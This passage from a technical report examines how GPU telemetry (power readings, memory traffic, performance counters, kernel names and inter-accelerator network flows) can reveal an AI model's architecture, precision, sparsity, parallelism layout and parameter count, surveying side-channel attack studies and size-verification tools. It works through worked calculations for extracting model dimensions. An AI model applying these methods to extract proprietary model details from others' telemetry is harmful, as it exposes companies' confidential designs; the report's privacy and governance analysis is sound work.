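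Gargiulo and Kulp worked at the opposite extreme, using a current probe that took ten million samples a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary workloads, covering 17 open-weight language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. However, all the workloads ran on one GPU, so it is not yet known how well the result holds on other chips.

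Each of those traces contains 50 million samples. Rahman and Tajdari needed only 45 numbers for a five-second window and scored about as well, although the comparison is loose because their classifier had the easier task of choosing between two answers instead of three. Gargiulo and Kulp found that cutting their own sampling rate by a factor of 256 barely reduced accuracy. The probe's main advantage for recognizing training is therefore that the operator's software cannot falsify its measurements. Most of the extra detail is unnecessary for that purpose, but anyone who received the traces would still have it.

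If a customer persuaded a cloud company to switch off NVML reporting, external meters could still measure power use. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one of their desktops into a cheap smart plug and compared its readings with NVML's. For ordinary workloads, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every watt that NVML reported for the GPU, on top of a roughly constant 76 watts for the rest of the computer. The second-by-second match was far from perfect, and a meter covering a whole rack would combine the power use of many GPUs. But in a large training run, those GPUs' power use rises and falls together, so a rack's meter might show the rhythm of training quite clearly.

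## How memory traffic and timing reveal a network's architecture

Power and utilization readings summarize what a whole chip is doing. A record of its memory traffic is much more detailed, because the chip has to fetch each layer's weights and inputs before it can use them. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) used the addresses, order and timing of memory requests to narrow an image-recognition network's design down to a short list. This worked even when the accelerator encrypted its data, because encryption hides the values but the accelerator still has to send the memory an address and a request to read or write.

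The threat is still current. A 2025 review of attacks on accelerators by Lee, Ashok and colleagues starts with an adversary who can reach only the memory and the data bus. Signals there are hard to tap on a modern AI chip, but someone who received memory-access logs wouldn't need to tap them. The 2018 result relies on memory addresses, which NVIDIA's counters don't record, so it applies directly only to the most detailed logs a chip could keep. But other researchers have extracted much of the same information from far less detailed data.

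### From addresses to layer sizes

Hua and colleagues studied convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. Each layer takes in a stack of square grids of numbers; for the first layer, these are the image's red, green and blue values. The layer slides small filters made of weights across the stack, and each filter produces one output grid.

When a layer finishes, its output is in memory, and the next layer begins by reading it. The first read of something the chip has just written therefore marks the boundary between two layers. Between one boundary and the next, an observer can count the input values read, the weights read and the output values written. Weights are easy to tell apart from the rest because the chip never writes them during inference. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, set out how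 these counts depend on the layer's dimensions:

input values = w_in² × d_in

output values = w_out² × d_out

weights = f² × d_in × d_out

Here w is the width of a grid, d is the number of grids in a stack and f is the width of a filter. If the layer has no pooling step to shrink its output, the widths must also satisfy w_out = (w_in − f + p) ÷ s + 1, where s is the distance the filter moves each time and p is the padding at the edges.

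The equations allow few possible designs for the first layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. An observer would count 154,587 input values, 34,848 weights and 69,984 output values in that layer. If the observer knows that the image has three colours, only three whole-number combinations fit: 96 filters of width 11, 24 of width 22, or 6 of width 44. Every candidate that Hua and colleagues list for this layer has 96 filters of width 11, and the candidates differ only in padding and pooling.

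Each layer must also accept the output of the layer before it, which rules out most combinations. This left 24 complete networks that were consistent with AlexNet's memory traffic. Their accuracy after training ranged from 46.5 to 58.8 percent, so someone who wanted a working copy could train all of them and keep the best.

SqueezeNet, a newer network, consists mostly of repeated blocks. Treating each block separately left too many combinations to test without heavy computation, but assuming that all the blocks were alike left only nine candidate architectures. Liu and colleagues got similarly short lists for four small networks, using simulated traces. Their method left 4 candidates for the four-layer network, 6 for the five-layer, 1 for the seven-layer and 8 for the eight-layer, so extra layers don't always add uncertainty.

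### Getting by with less detail

A network's architecture determines the sizes of the matrices it multiplies. In a simple layer, the weight matrix has one row for each input and one column for each output. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) used this relationship to narrow down the architectures of networks running on ordinary processors, which handled much of the industry's inference at the time. A spy program shared a processor with the network and estimated the matrix sizes from the network's use of the cache, a small, fast store of recent data. The paper tested this attack on two families of image networks, VGG and ResNet. For a VGG network running on one common software library, the attack cut the number of possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16.

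In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) estimated a network's depth using only the total time a processor took to answer, which rises roughly in proportion to the number of layers. An automated search among networks of that depth then found substitutes for VGG-type networks with accuracy within 5 percent of the original. The timing only narrowed the search, which contributed most of the result.

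GPUs leak in similar ways. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), describes an attack called Leaky DNN, which recovered layer dimensions from delays when a shared GPU switches between programs. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) put a $3 magnetic sensor next to the GPU's power cable and ran nothing on the victim's machine. A GPU finishes each step of a network before it starts the next, and the signal drops sharply in between. The signal between two drops indicates the step's type and size.

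Maia and colleagues report using a magnetic sensor to recover the full structure of networks as deep as ResNet101, provided they knew the input size. They say that DeepSniffer, an earlier GPU attack based on memory traffic, chose layer sizes at random from fixed lists. Gargiulo and Kulp later clamped a current probe around the same kind of cable that Maia and colleagues had measured, but used it only to recognize types of workload. The magnetic-sensor results suggest that the probe's traces could have supported much more detailed conclusions.

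The study closest to ordinary telemetry is *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, by Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021). They assumed that the accelerator encrypted both addresses and data, and they recorded only how many bytes it read from memory, the kind of figure cloud operators already collect to balance loads. Across six image networks, they found 73.9 percent of the layer boundaries. Given the boundaries, they identified the type of layer correctly 95.3 percent of the time, and 82.6 percent of the time when they used only each layer's duration.

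The method worked less well on deeper networks, and only a third of the boundaries it reported for ResNet50 were real. The accelerator was also a slow experimental one, and its counter took 250,000 readings a second, while NVIDIA's monitoring software takes at most ten. When Banerjee and colleagues made the accelerator pad its traffic to a constant rate, finding the boundaries became practically impossible, but the padding reduced performance by an average of 14.6 percent.

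### What recent attacks add

Most of these experiments are dated because they targeted vision networks far smaller than today's language models. In 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues still listed threats to transformers as a direction for future research.

Newer attacks are easier to carry out, though they don't necessarily extract more detail. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, a paper by Kim, Lim and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes an attack that exploits the way programs take turns on a shared NVIDIA GPU. The length of a program's turns depends on what it is doing, and a second program can measure these lengths while running only an empty loop. From them, a classifier identified which of 20 known image networks the first program was training. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was 94.4 percent across three generations of GPU. Changing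 the training images made almost no difference.

The score fell to 73.7 percent on average when other programs ran in the background, and to 50.2 percent in the worst case. The attack doesn't use performance counters, so NVIDIA's default block on them doesn't stop it. But like the power fingerprints in the previous section, the attack can only recognize a design it has seen before. Customers who rent whole GPUs have no other customers on the same GPU to spy on them this way, but a kernel trace would give its recipient similar timings.

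In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted the same probe to a mixture-of-experts language model and could usually tell which of two known sets of instructions the model was following. The instructions affect which experts the model uses for each token, which changes the timing. For this type of model, fine-grained timing can reveal something about the text as well as the architecture. Their software ran each selected expert as a separate piece of work. Software that runs the experts in a fixed sequence would presumably leak less.

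### Why weights are harder to recover

In a dense model, the chip reads the same addresses in the same order regardless of the weights' values. Two models of the same shape would therefore produce the same memory traffic, so no analysis of it could tell them apart. Maia and colleagues similarly found that the magnetic signal they measured depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers involved.

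Memory traffic and timing can also depend on the values a network processes. Some accelerators save memory traffic by not storing zeros, so the amount they write depends partly on the weights, and Hua and colleagues found that this leaks information about the weights' values. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time taken by AMX, a matrix unit built into Intel processors, depends on the data it multiplies. Physical measurements can reveal the weights themselves. In *SCA Strikes Back*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues recovered the weights of networks on a small edge device by feeding it known random inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered the weights of convolutional layers from an NVIDIA GPU's electromagnetic emissions.

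None of these experiments recovered a model with billions of parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that attackers stealing a cryptographic key need only a short string of fixed length, whereas a network can have billions of weights, and the amount of information each weight leaks varies from layer to layer.

The small size of a slow telemetry log is an obstacle to recovering a model's weights from it. A server with eight GPUs that logs the nine utilization readings for each GPU once a second, at two bytes per reading, would produce about 4.5 gigabytes a year. The 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, or 35 if the company compresses them to 4 bits each. Even if the log contained only information about the weights, it would take nearly eight years to reach the size of the compressed version.

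Fast probes don't have this limit, since ten million two-byte samples a second would add up to 140 gigabytes in about two hours. But on a GPU doing 400 trillion operations a second, each sample covers 40 million operations, and an attacker would have to separate one weight's effect from those of all the others. On the evidence so far, recovering a large language model's weights from telemetry looks infeasible.

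Knowing the architecture can still help someone copy a model. Yan and colleagues note that existing attacks for recovering a network's weights from its answers assumed the attacker already knew the architecture.

### How much a transformer's traffic gives away

Vision networks are difficult targets in one respect, because filter sizes and grid widths can change from layer to layer. A transformer repeats nearly the same layer dozens of times, so the assumption that reduced SqueezeNet to nine candidates is usually safe. Depth, width, feed-forward size, number of attention heads and vocabulary size describe most of a dense model. Describing a mixture-of-experts model also requires the number of experts and how many each token uses.

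In the 70-billion-parameter model, a standard attention matrix has width² parameters, which take up 134 megabytes at two bytes each. An observer who saw the chip read a block of that size could divide the number of bytes by two and take the square root to get the width, 8,192. Counting how many times the pattern of reads repeats would give the depth, 80 layers. Software can merge several matrices into one, and tensor parallelism would leave each GPU with an eighth of the matrix, so the observer would need to know or guess how the company had arranged the matrices. None of the studies above tested this on a large transformer, but the arithmetic is simpler than for AlexNet.

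The head count is harder to infer from memory traffic because dividing a matrix among more heads doesn't change its size. Power readings might reveal it, given how well Chaudhuri and colleagues could distinguish head counts in small models. The traffic also reveals very little about how the company trained the model. A rival that learned the depth and width could have picked similar dimensions from published models anyway. The leak would matter more if the company had departed from the usual design, for instance by alternating two kinds of attention layer, which might show up as an irregular pattern of reads.

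Total traffic reveals the model's size even without addresses. To generate one token for a single user, the chips have to read every weight in a dense model once:

bytes read per token ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

= 70 billion × 2 = 140 gigabytes.

If memory counters show 2.8 terabytes a second across the server and the service produces 20 tokens a second, the recipient can calculate that the server moves 140 gigabytes per token. That fits a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each or 140 billion at one byte each. To tell which, the recipient needs to know the number format, which some chips report through separate counters.

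The chips also read keys and values, stored results that let the model refer back to earlier tokens, so traffic grows as a conversation gets longer. In a standard transformer, each earlier token adds 2 × layers × width numbers, or about 2.6 megabytes in this model. The weights come to about 12 × layers × width² numbers, so dividing the weight traffic by the growth per token gives roughly 6 × width. From 140 gigabytes and 2.6 megabytes, a recipient would estimate a width of about 8,900 and a depth of 74, compared with the true values of 8,192 and 80. Many recent models share keys and values among several attention heads, so the recipient would also have to guess how many heads share them, though there are only a few common choices.

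All this assumes one user at a time, but a commercial service normally handles many requests together, and the chips read each weight once for the whole batch. With a batch of 64, the same 140 gigabytes produces 64 tokens, and a recipient who didn't know the batch size would conclude that the model had 1.1 billion parameters. Expert routing complicates the estimate further. The table compares the dense model with a mixture-of-experts model that also has 70 billion parameters but uses a tenth of them for each token. It leaves out keys and values, and assumes that all the parameters belong to experts and that tokens are routed to experts at random.

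| Tokens in the batch | Dense model: GB read per step | Dense model: GB per token | Mixture of experts: GB read per step | Mixture of experts: GB per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 140 | 17.5 | 80 | 10 |
| 64 | 140 | 2.2 | 140 | 2.2 |

At a batch size of one, the mixture-of-experts model's weight traffic looks like that of a dense model with 7 billion parameters. At a batch size of 64, its tokens together use almost all the experts, so its weight traffic matches that of a dense model with the same total number of parameters. A recipient who saw traffic at both sizes could calculate the total number of parameters and the number used per token, which they could not separate using the nine utilization readings. A log covering several months might well include both batch sizes, because demand falls at night.

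In a busy service, keys and values again make the model's size harder to infer from memory traffic, since each user has their own. For the dense model, 64 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would add 168 gigabytes of traffic per step, more than the weights. Training and long-prompt processing hide the model's size even better, because they handle thousands of tokens for each read of the weights and much of their traffic consists of intermediate results.

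Slow sampling gives only limited protection. At ten readings a second and 20 tokens a second, each reading covers two tokens, or 160 passes through a layer, so the boundaries that Banerjee and colleagues looked for would disappear. The average traffic per token could still be calculated, even from a counter that reports once a minute, because it depends only on totals.

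## How performance counters reveal precision, sparsity and custom kernels

Performance counters can usually distinguish a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights from a 140-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights, because many of them count only one kind of arithmetic. Memory traffic alone can't distinguish the two models. Counters can also expose skipped calculations and hand-written kernels, which are hard to detect from total memory traffic.

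Of NVIDIA's two main tools for reading the counters, DCGM gives averages for the whole chip, while Nsight Compute reports on each kernel separately, including its name, its duration, the bytes it loaded and the operations it ran on each type of arithmetic unit. *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) lists other measurements, such as cache hits and the reasons instructions had to wait. AMD's accelerators have similar counters, including a separate class for matrix multiply-add operations, according to *MI300 and MI200 series performance counters and metrics*, Debian's copy of AMD's documentation.

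### Numeric precision

In the 70-billion-parameter run, each layer has several attention matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 weights. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU an eighth of each matrix, or a block of 8,192 by 1,024. Suppose one kernel multiplies this block by the data for 8,192 tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so

operations = 2 × tokens × rows × columns

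= 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 1,024 ≈ 137 billion.

The number format doesn't change that count, but it changes most of the other readings. The 8-bit column below is for a kernel that still writes its output at 16 bits, as is common, on a GPU that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

| One kernel on one GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 137 billion |
| Input read | 134 MB | 67 MB |
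| Weights read | 16.8 MB | 8.4 MB |
| Output written | 16.8 MB | 16.8 MB |
| Operations per byte moved | 819 | 1,490 |
| Duration | 0.34 ms at 400 TFLOP/s | 0.17 ms at 800 TFLOP/s |

A recipient who knew the size of the multiplication could use the bytes or the duration to tell the two formats apart, even on a chip that doesn't count each format separately. Real traffic wouldn't match the table exactly, because a GPU sometimes reads the same data from memory twice and sometimes finds it in the cache instead. But the totals, 168 and 92 megabytes, are far enough apart to distinguish the formats despite a moderate error.

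High activity on the counters for the ordinary 32-bit units doesn't mean that the model has 32-bit weights. Companies that train in 16 or 8 bits usually keep some steps, such as the optimizer update, in 32 bits for accuracy. Those steps run on the ordinary units, while the tensor cores do the matrix multiplication.

On chips that report each format separately, DCGM's averages are enough to estimate the mix of formats. If 8-bit tensor arithmetic is active in 30 percent of cycles and 16-bit in 10 percent, about six-sevenths of the matrix arithmetic is in 8 bits, because an 8-bit cycle does twice as much work. Over several months, a recipient could see when the company changed its precision recipe. Identifying the format each layer uses would require kernel-level readings. None of the experiments described here tried to recover a customer's precision recipe, though the inference requires little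 beyond knowing what each counter measures.

A good recipe can save a company millions of dollars on chips. If matrix multiplication takes 80 percent of each step in the 70-billion-parameter run, and 8-bit arithmetic halves that time, each step takes 60 percent as long. The company could then do the same training in the same time with about 614 GPUs instead of 1,024. At the $30,000 per GPU that Baker and colleagues assumed, it would save about $12 million.

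Training can fail when the numbers are too coarse, so engineers have to find out which calculations can tolerate lower precision. The programme of ASPLOS (2026), a computer-systems conference, includes SNIP, a method from the University of Michigan and Meta for training language models partly in formats smaller than 8 bits. SNIP adapts the mix of formats instead of fixing it in advance. A rival with a kernel-level log of such a run could see which calculations ended up in which format without running the experiments behind that choice. Meta's engineers chose to publish their method, so not every company treats such methods as secrets.

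### Sparsity

A network is sparse if many of its weights are zero, or if it uses only some of its weights for each input. Software that skips the unused weights does less arithmetic, which lowers the operation count. If the kernel above did 69 billion operations instead of 137 billion, it might have skipped half the weights or processed half as many tokens. Processing half as many tokens would also halve the input traffic, so the recipient could rule that out if the traffic had not changed.

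The same comparison works for a mixture-of-experts model. A dense model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token in the forward pass, but a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that uses only 7 billion parameters per token needs about 14 billion. A recipient who knew the number of tokens and how much memory the weights take up could then estimate the model's total size and the share of its parameters used for each token.

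However, a sparse model can look like a dense one in a GPU profile. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) pruned 36 image-recognition networks to half their capacity, in effect setting the least important weights to zero. It then tested seven classifiers trained to recognize the unpruned networks from their GPU profiles, and two still identified every pruned network. PyTorch, the software that ran the networks, multiplies by the zeros anyway, so pruning barely changed the profiles.

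Counters therefore reveal sparsity only if the software takes advantage of it. This limit should not reassure customers much, because a company whose software skips the zeros has a cost advantage to protect. Estimating how sparse a customer's model is from counters is still only a theoretical calculation, which the experiment on pruned networks didn't attempt.

### Kernel names

A kernel's name can reveal how it computes, including its precision. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler that lists each kernel a program ran, how many times it was called and how long it took. Their list for the image network GoogLeNet includes a kernel whose name begins "volta_scudnn_winograd_128x128". Under NVIDIA's naming conventions, this gives the chip generation the kernel was written for (Volta), the precision (s for single, or 32-bit), the library (cuDNN), the calculation method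 (Winograd) and the size of the blocks it works on (128x128).

The number of calls to a kernel is just as useful, because it can show how many layers of a given type a network has. In ten runs of GoogLeNet, the program called one kernel for batch normalization, a rescaling step, 570 times. That is 57 calls per run, one for each batch-normalization layer in PyTorch's version of the network.

To test how much these profiles reveal, O’Brien Weiss and colleagues recorded 50 for each of the 36 networks in PyTorch's vision library and trained classifiers to tell them apart. Four of the classifiers were 100 percent accurate with only three numbers:

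- the total time in a kernel that compares numbers
- the average time per call to a batch-normalization kernel
- the total time in a convolution kernel

None of these depends on the order in which the kernels ran, so hiding that order would not have protected the networks. A classifier given only the clock speeds, temperature and power from the same profiles was right at most 60 percent of the time, so for these networks the kernel data revealed much more than the slower readings.

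The attack still worked when the target network had different weights and a different number of output categories. Most of the classifiers needed only one 45-second profile of each network to learn from. Changing the GPU reduced accuracy much more. When trained on one type of GPU and tested on another, the best classifier was 72 to 75 percent accurate, and all the others were right less than half the time. Cloud operators and vendors wouldn't have this problem, since they own the same types of chip that their customers use.

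Like the power fingerprints, this attack can only match a network to a list of known designs. But O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also wrote a program that reads traces from PyTorch's own profiler, which records each layer's settings along with its kernels. The program used these traces to generate PyTorch code for every network in the vision library. Someone with traces this detailed could reconstruct a network they had never seen, provided the program supported its layer types.

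None of the 36 networks was a language model. Transformers use fewer kinds of kernel, so kernel names might reveal less about them. The number and duration of the kernel calls would presumably still reflect the model's depth and width.

### Spotting a custom kernel

Most customers run kernels from NVIDIA's libraries or popular open-source software, so an unfamiliar kernel name stands out. Because a customer could rename a kernel, a recipient of the telemetry might prefer a hash, a short code computed from the compiled program. Identical programs have identical hashes, and changing a single instruction changes the hash. A recipient with the hashes of all the standard kernels could pick out the rest, although a new compiler version can also change a standard kernel's hash. Sequences of kernels can serve as fingerprints too, as in *Penrose* (2025), a scheme for profiling GPUs in everyday use.

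A name or hash shows that a kernel is unusual, but the counters may show what it does. Programmers often write custom kernels to fuse several steps into one, which keeps intermediate results on the chip. In attention, for example, each head scores every token in a text against every other. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 64 attention heads, 8 on each GPU. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the 8 heads together produce 537 million scores, or 1.07 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Simple software writes the scores to memory and reads them back, which adds at least 2.1 gigabytes of traffic. A fused kernel keeps the scores on the chip and moves only its inputs and output, about 67 megabytes.

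Both versions do about 275 billion operations of matrix arithmetic, so the fused version does roughly 4,100 operations per byte moved, compared with 124 for the simple version. Fused attention is now standard, so that ratio wouldn't surprise anyone. But a rival who saw a ratio that no known kernel produces would learn that the company had found a way to move less data, and roughly how much less. SwiftSpec, a faster inference method that ByteDance engineers presented at ASPLOS, also uses fused kernels.

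*Omniwise* (2025) describes a small language model that predicts the counter values of GPU kernels, and 90 percent of its predictions came within 10 percent of the measured value. A rival with a customer's readings could use a tool like this to test a guess, by predicting the counters of a kernel it had designed and comparing them with the customer's. Inferring code from counters is much harder, since many different programs would produce the same counts.

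*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared kernels' counter readings with reference recordings to detect tampering. Under controlled conditions, it caught up to 100 percent of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate as low as zero. A recipient of the telemetry who had recordings of NVIDIA's standard kernels could presumably use the same comparison to notice a modified one. But the program under test ran small marker functions before and after each kernel to help line up the recordings, and a customer trying to hide a modification wouldn't add them.

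### Checking a model's size with the same counters

Counters that expose a model's dimensions can also be used to check a company's claims about the model's size. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses per-kernel counters to check whether a language model is above a claimed minimum size or below a claimed maximum. Checking the minimum matters to people who pay for a large model and suspect that the provider is running a cheaper one. Checking the maximum would be useful for enforcing a rule that limits model size.

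One of the readings they use is the number of bytes loaded by the kernel that multiplies by the query, key and value matrices, which attention uses to compare tokens. When the 70-billion-parameter model generates a token, each of 8 GPUs loads an eighth of these three matrices, or 50.33 megabytes at 16 bits. If the three matrices are all square, a recipient can calculate

width = √(bytes per GPU × GPUs ÷ (matrices × bytes per weight))

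= √(50.33 million × 8 ÷ (3 × 2)) ≈ 8,192.

The recipient needs to know the precision first. Assuming 8-bit weights would give a width of about 11,600.

The project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, compares the measured bytes with the values theory predicts. It also contains tests with GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100 GPUs. In each test, the software searches for a model that would violate the claim and still fit the readings.

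For a 70-billion-parameter model, one test of a minimum would use a true claim of at least 52.5 billion parameters, or 0.75 times the true size, and the search should find no smaller model that fits. The other would use a false claim of at least 87.5 billion, or 1.25 times the true size, and the search should disprove it by finding a smaller model that fits. The tests of a maximum use the same two multiples with the expected results reversed. A developer might try to hide an oversized model by splitting its layers into smaller multiplications, and the repository includes tests of that too.

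The repository's instructions explain how to measure the error rates and the slowdown but don't state the results, so they show what the method is meant to do but give little evidence of its reliability. The slowdown may not matter much for occasional checks. Each test of a minimum size generates only two tokens, so even a very slow profiler would interrupt the service only briefly.

Whether Xu and colleagues' approach preserves privacy, as they say it does, depends on who runs the check. If the search can rule out every model below 52.5 billion parameters and every model above 87.5 billion, whoever holds the readings knows the size to within 25 percent, and the width calculation suggests they could often estimate it more closely. A regulator who received the counters to enforce a size limit would also learn the model's architecture.

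### Who can read the counters

By default, NVIDIA lets only administrators read the counters, a restriction that stems from an attack by Naghibijouybari and colleagues. They ran a spy program on the same GPU as a small neural network and read only the spy's own counters. The two programs competed for memory, cache and arithmetic units, so the network's activity changed the spy's readings. The best classifier identified the size of the network's input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536 neurons, with 88.6 percent precision. The researchers called this a proof of concept, and it recovered only one dimension of a simple program on a desktop graphics card. They suggested a milder remedy than NVIDIA's block: limiting how often programs could read the counters or rounding the values.

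More recent work suggests that counters might also reveal something about training data. *TranScope* (2026) compared counter values on Intel processors for examples that a model had trained on and examples it had never seen. For an image model with 86 million parameters, the two groups differed by 2.52 standard deviations on one counter, which is a very large gap. Most of the other differences were smaller, and the study used a lenient threshold, accepting differences that chance alone would produce up to 15 percent of the time. The experiments also used general-purpose processors and models hundreds of times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter one. The finding is a reason for caution about sharing counters, but it doesn't show that a GPU log would expose a large model's training data.

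A cloud operator can easily get chip-wide readings. NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry with AIPerf* explains that Dynamo, the company's inference software, comes with DCGM already set up. Per-kernel counters are harder to get. Almusaddar and colleagues point out that CUPTI, NVIDIA's standard interface for these counters, can profile only kernels that share a software context with the profiler. In practice, the profiler has to run as part of the customer's program. An operator who wanted those readings through CUPTI would need the customer's cooperation or would have to supply the software the customer runs.

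New hardware could remove that obstacle. Almusaddar and colleagues found that existing counters were slow to sample and that reading them added too much overhead, so they designed a version of their monitor that checks kernels on the chip, without involving the driver or host processor. It slowed programs by an average of 4.6 percent. If a manufacturer built something similar for governance and let it export the readings, kernel-level telemetry would have low enough overhead to leave on.

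## What traffic between accelerators reveals about a training run

The readings covered so far describe one chip, or at most one server. But each GPU in the 70-billion-parameter run holds only a thirty-second of the model, about 2.19 billion parameters, and exchanges data with other GPUs many times per training step. Records of these exchanges show how the company divided the model among its chips. Cloud operators already work this out from network data to keep their clusters running. In principle, the same records would also reveal the model's size, width and depth, although nobody seems to have tried that on a real customer's run.

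### Collective operations

Engineers usually move data between GPUs by calling a collective operation, in which a group of GPUs combines or redistributes data. A library such as NVIDIA's NCCL arranges the individual messages. Four of these operations account for most of the traffic in training. In the table, N is the number of GPUs in the group and M is the size of the full set of data in bytes.

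| Operation | What each GPU ends up with | Bytes each GPU sends | Typical source in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | The sum of everyone's data | 2(N−1)/N × M | Gradients in data parallelism, partial results in tensor parallelism |
| Reduce-scatter | One share of that sum | (N−1)/N × M | Gradients, when the copies divide the optimizer's records among themselves |
| All-gather | Everyone's shares, joined together | (N−1)/N × M | Updated weights, in the same case |
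| All-to-all | A different piece from every other GPU | (N−1)/N × M, if the pieces are equal | Tokens on their way to and from experts |

Pipeline parallelism doesn't need a collective operation, because each stage just sends its output to the next.

The factor for all-reduce comes from the usual method, which arranges the GPUs in a ring. Each GPU cuts its data into N chunks and passes one to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After N−1 rounds, every GPU holds the finished sum for one chunk. The finished chunks then travel around the ring for another N−1 rounds, until every GPU has all of them. *The Life of a Token* (2026) compares this with the naive method, in which each GPU sends all its data to every other GPU. With 32 GPUs, each one would send 31 times M under the naive method, but only 1.94 times M in the ring.

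### From a traffic map to the parallelism layout

Suppose the company trains on batches of 4.2 million tokens, or 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each of the 32 copies of the model then handles 16 sequences per step, and I'll assume it sends them through the pipeline one at a time. A recipient with a complete log of the traffic would see three patterns:

- The 8 GPUs in a server exchange partial results over NVLink almost constantly. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) notes that the Megatron-LM scheme for tensor parallelism uses all-reduces for this. There are normally two per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a GPU with 20 layers takes part in 1,280 of them per step.
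- Each GPU sends messages of one fixed size to a GPU in the next pipeline stage during the forward pass, and gets messages of the same size back during the backward pass.
- Once per step, each GPU exchanges a much larger amount of data with its 31 counterparts in the other copies.

Linking the GPUs that exchange each type of traffic gives 128 groups of 8, 256 chains of 4 and 32 rings of 32, which is the company's 8 by 4 by 32 layout.

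Operators can get most of this from much less detailed data. Alibaba Cloud wants to know which connections a training job uses so that it can test them for faults, but for privacy reasons it can see very little of its customers' models. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company infers the connections from the throughput of each network card, recorded once a second. These readings don't identify the card at the other end.

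The method relies on each copy of a model doing the same work on different text. GPUs in the same position in different copies therefore send their bursts of traffic in the same rhythm. The software breaks each GPU's throughput into frequencies and groups the GPUs whose frequencies match. The size of a group is the number of copies, and dividing the total number of GPUs by it gives the number of GPUs per copy. Small delays between bursts show the order of the pipeline stages. In a 512-GPU example with an 8 by 8 by 8 layout, each GPU needs network connections to only nine others, which would be its seven counterparts and two pipeline neighbours.

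Liu and colleagues evaluated the system on six months of data from more than 2 million training tasks. It detected network failures with 98.2 percent precision and 99.3 percent recall, so the inferred maps were evidently good enough for finding faults, but they don't report how often the layouts were correct. They also warn that the method may fail when customers are debugging software or using new forms of parallelism. A training step on their cloud typically takes about 30 seconds, which gives the software 30 readings per step, while the four-second steps assumed earlier for the 70-billion-parameter run would give it only four.

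Network flow records, which do identify both ends of each connection, work better. Another monitoring system, LLMPrism, has helped diagnose slow jobs on a large production training platform since October 2024. In results from 2025, it used only one minute of network flows to identify the data-parallel and pipeline-parallel groups in five 1,024-GPU jobs with 100 percent accuracy. It also reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3 percent. Five jobs are too few to show that it would always succeed, but these were production runs as large as the one in the example, and few of the leakage results in earlier sections come from anything close to that scale.

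Tensor-parallel traffic normally stays on NVLink inside a server, so it doesn't appear in network flows. The recipient can still infer the size of the tensor-parallel groups from the other numbers. With 1,024 GPUs, 32 copies of the model and 4 pipeline stages, each group must have 8 members.

### From gradient traffic to the number of parameters

Once a recipient has the layout, the size of the gradient exchange gives the size of the model. Each GPU has a gradient for each of its 2.19 billion parameters, which comes to 4.375 gigabytes at 16 bits. A ring all-reduce over 32 copies makes it send

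2 × 31 ÷ 32 × 4.375 GB ≈ 8.48 GB

in every step. A recipient who measured that amount could reverse the calculation:

parameters = bytes sent ÷ (2 × 31 ÷ 32) ÷ bytes per gradient × GPUs per copy

= 8.48 billion ÷ 1.9375 ÷ 2 × 32 ≈ 70 billion.

Memory readings gave only an upper limit of 120 billion for the same run. Gradient traffic is more informative because software doesn't send empty memory to other GPUs.

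The recipient might also learn the vocabulary's size, because the first pipeline stage holds a table with one row of 8,192 numbers for each token. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the table is split 8 ways, each first-stage GPU would send about half a gigabyte more per step than a GPU in the middle of the pipeline.

However, the calculation assumes that the copies exchange 16-bit gradients in a single all-reduce, and companies often do something else. The table gives the calculation's result when the recipient doesn't notice this difference.

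| What the company does | GB sent per GPU per step | Parameters the recipient would calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges 16-bit gradients, as the recipient assumes | 8.5 | 70 billion |
| Exchanges 32-bit gradients for accuracy | 17.0 | 140 billion |
| Compresses gradients to 8 bits | 4.2 | 35 billion |
| Divides the optimizer's records among the copies | 8.5 | 70 billion |
| Divides the weights as well, and collects them twice per step | 12.7 | 105 billion |

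Splitting the optimizer's state across the copies of the model, known as sharding, doesn't change the total amount of data they exchange. The copies do a reduce-scatter on the gradients and later an all-gather on the updated weights, which together move as much data as one all-reduce. The optimizer runs between these two steps, so a detailed log might show two bursts of traffic instead of one, and the recipient would learn that the company shards its optimizer.

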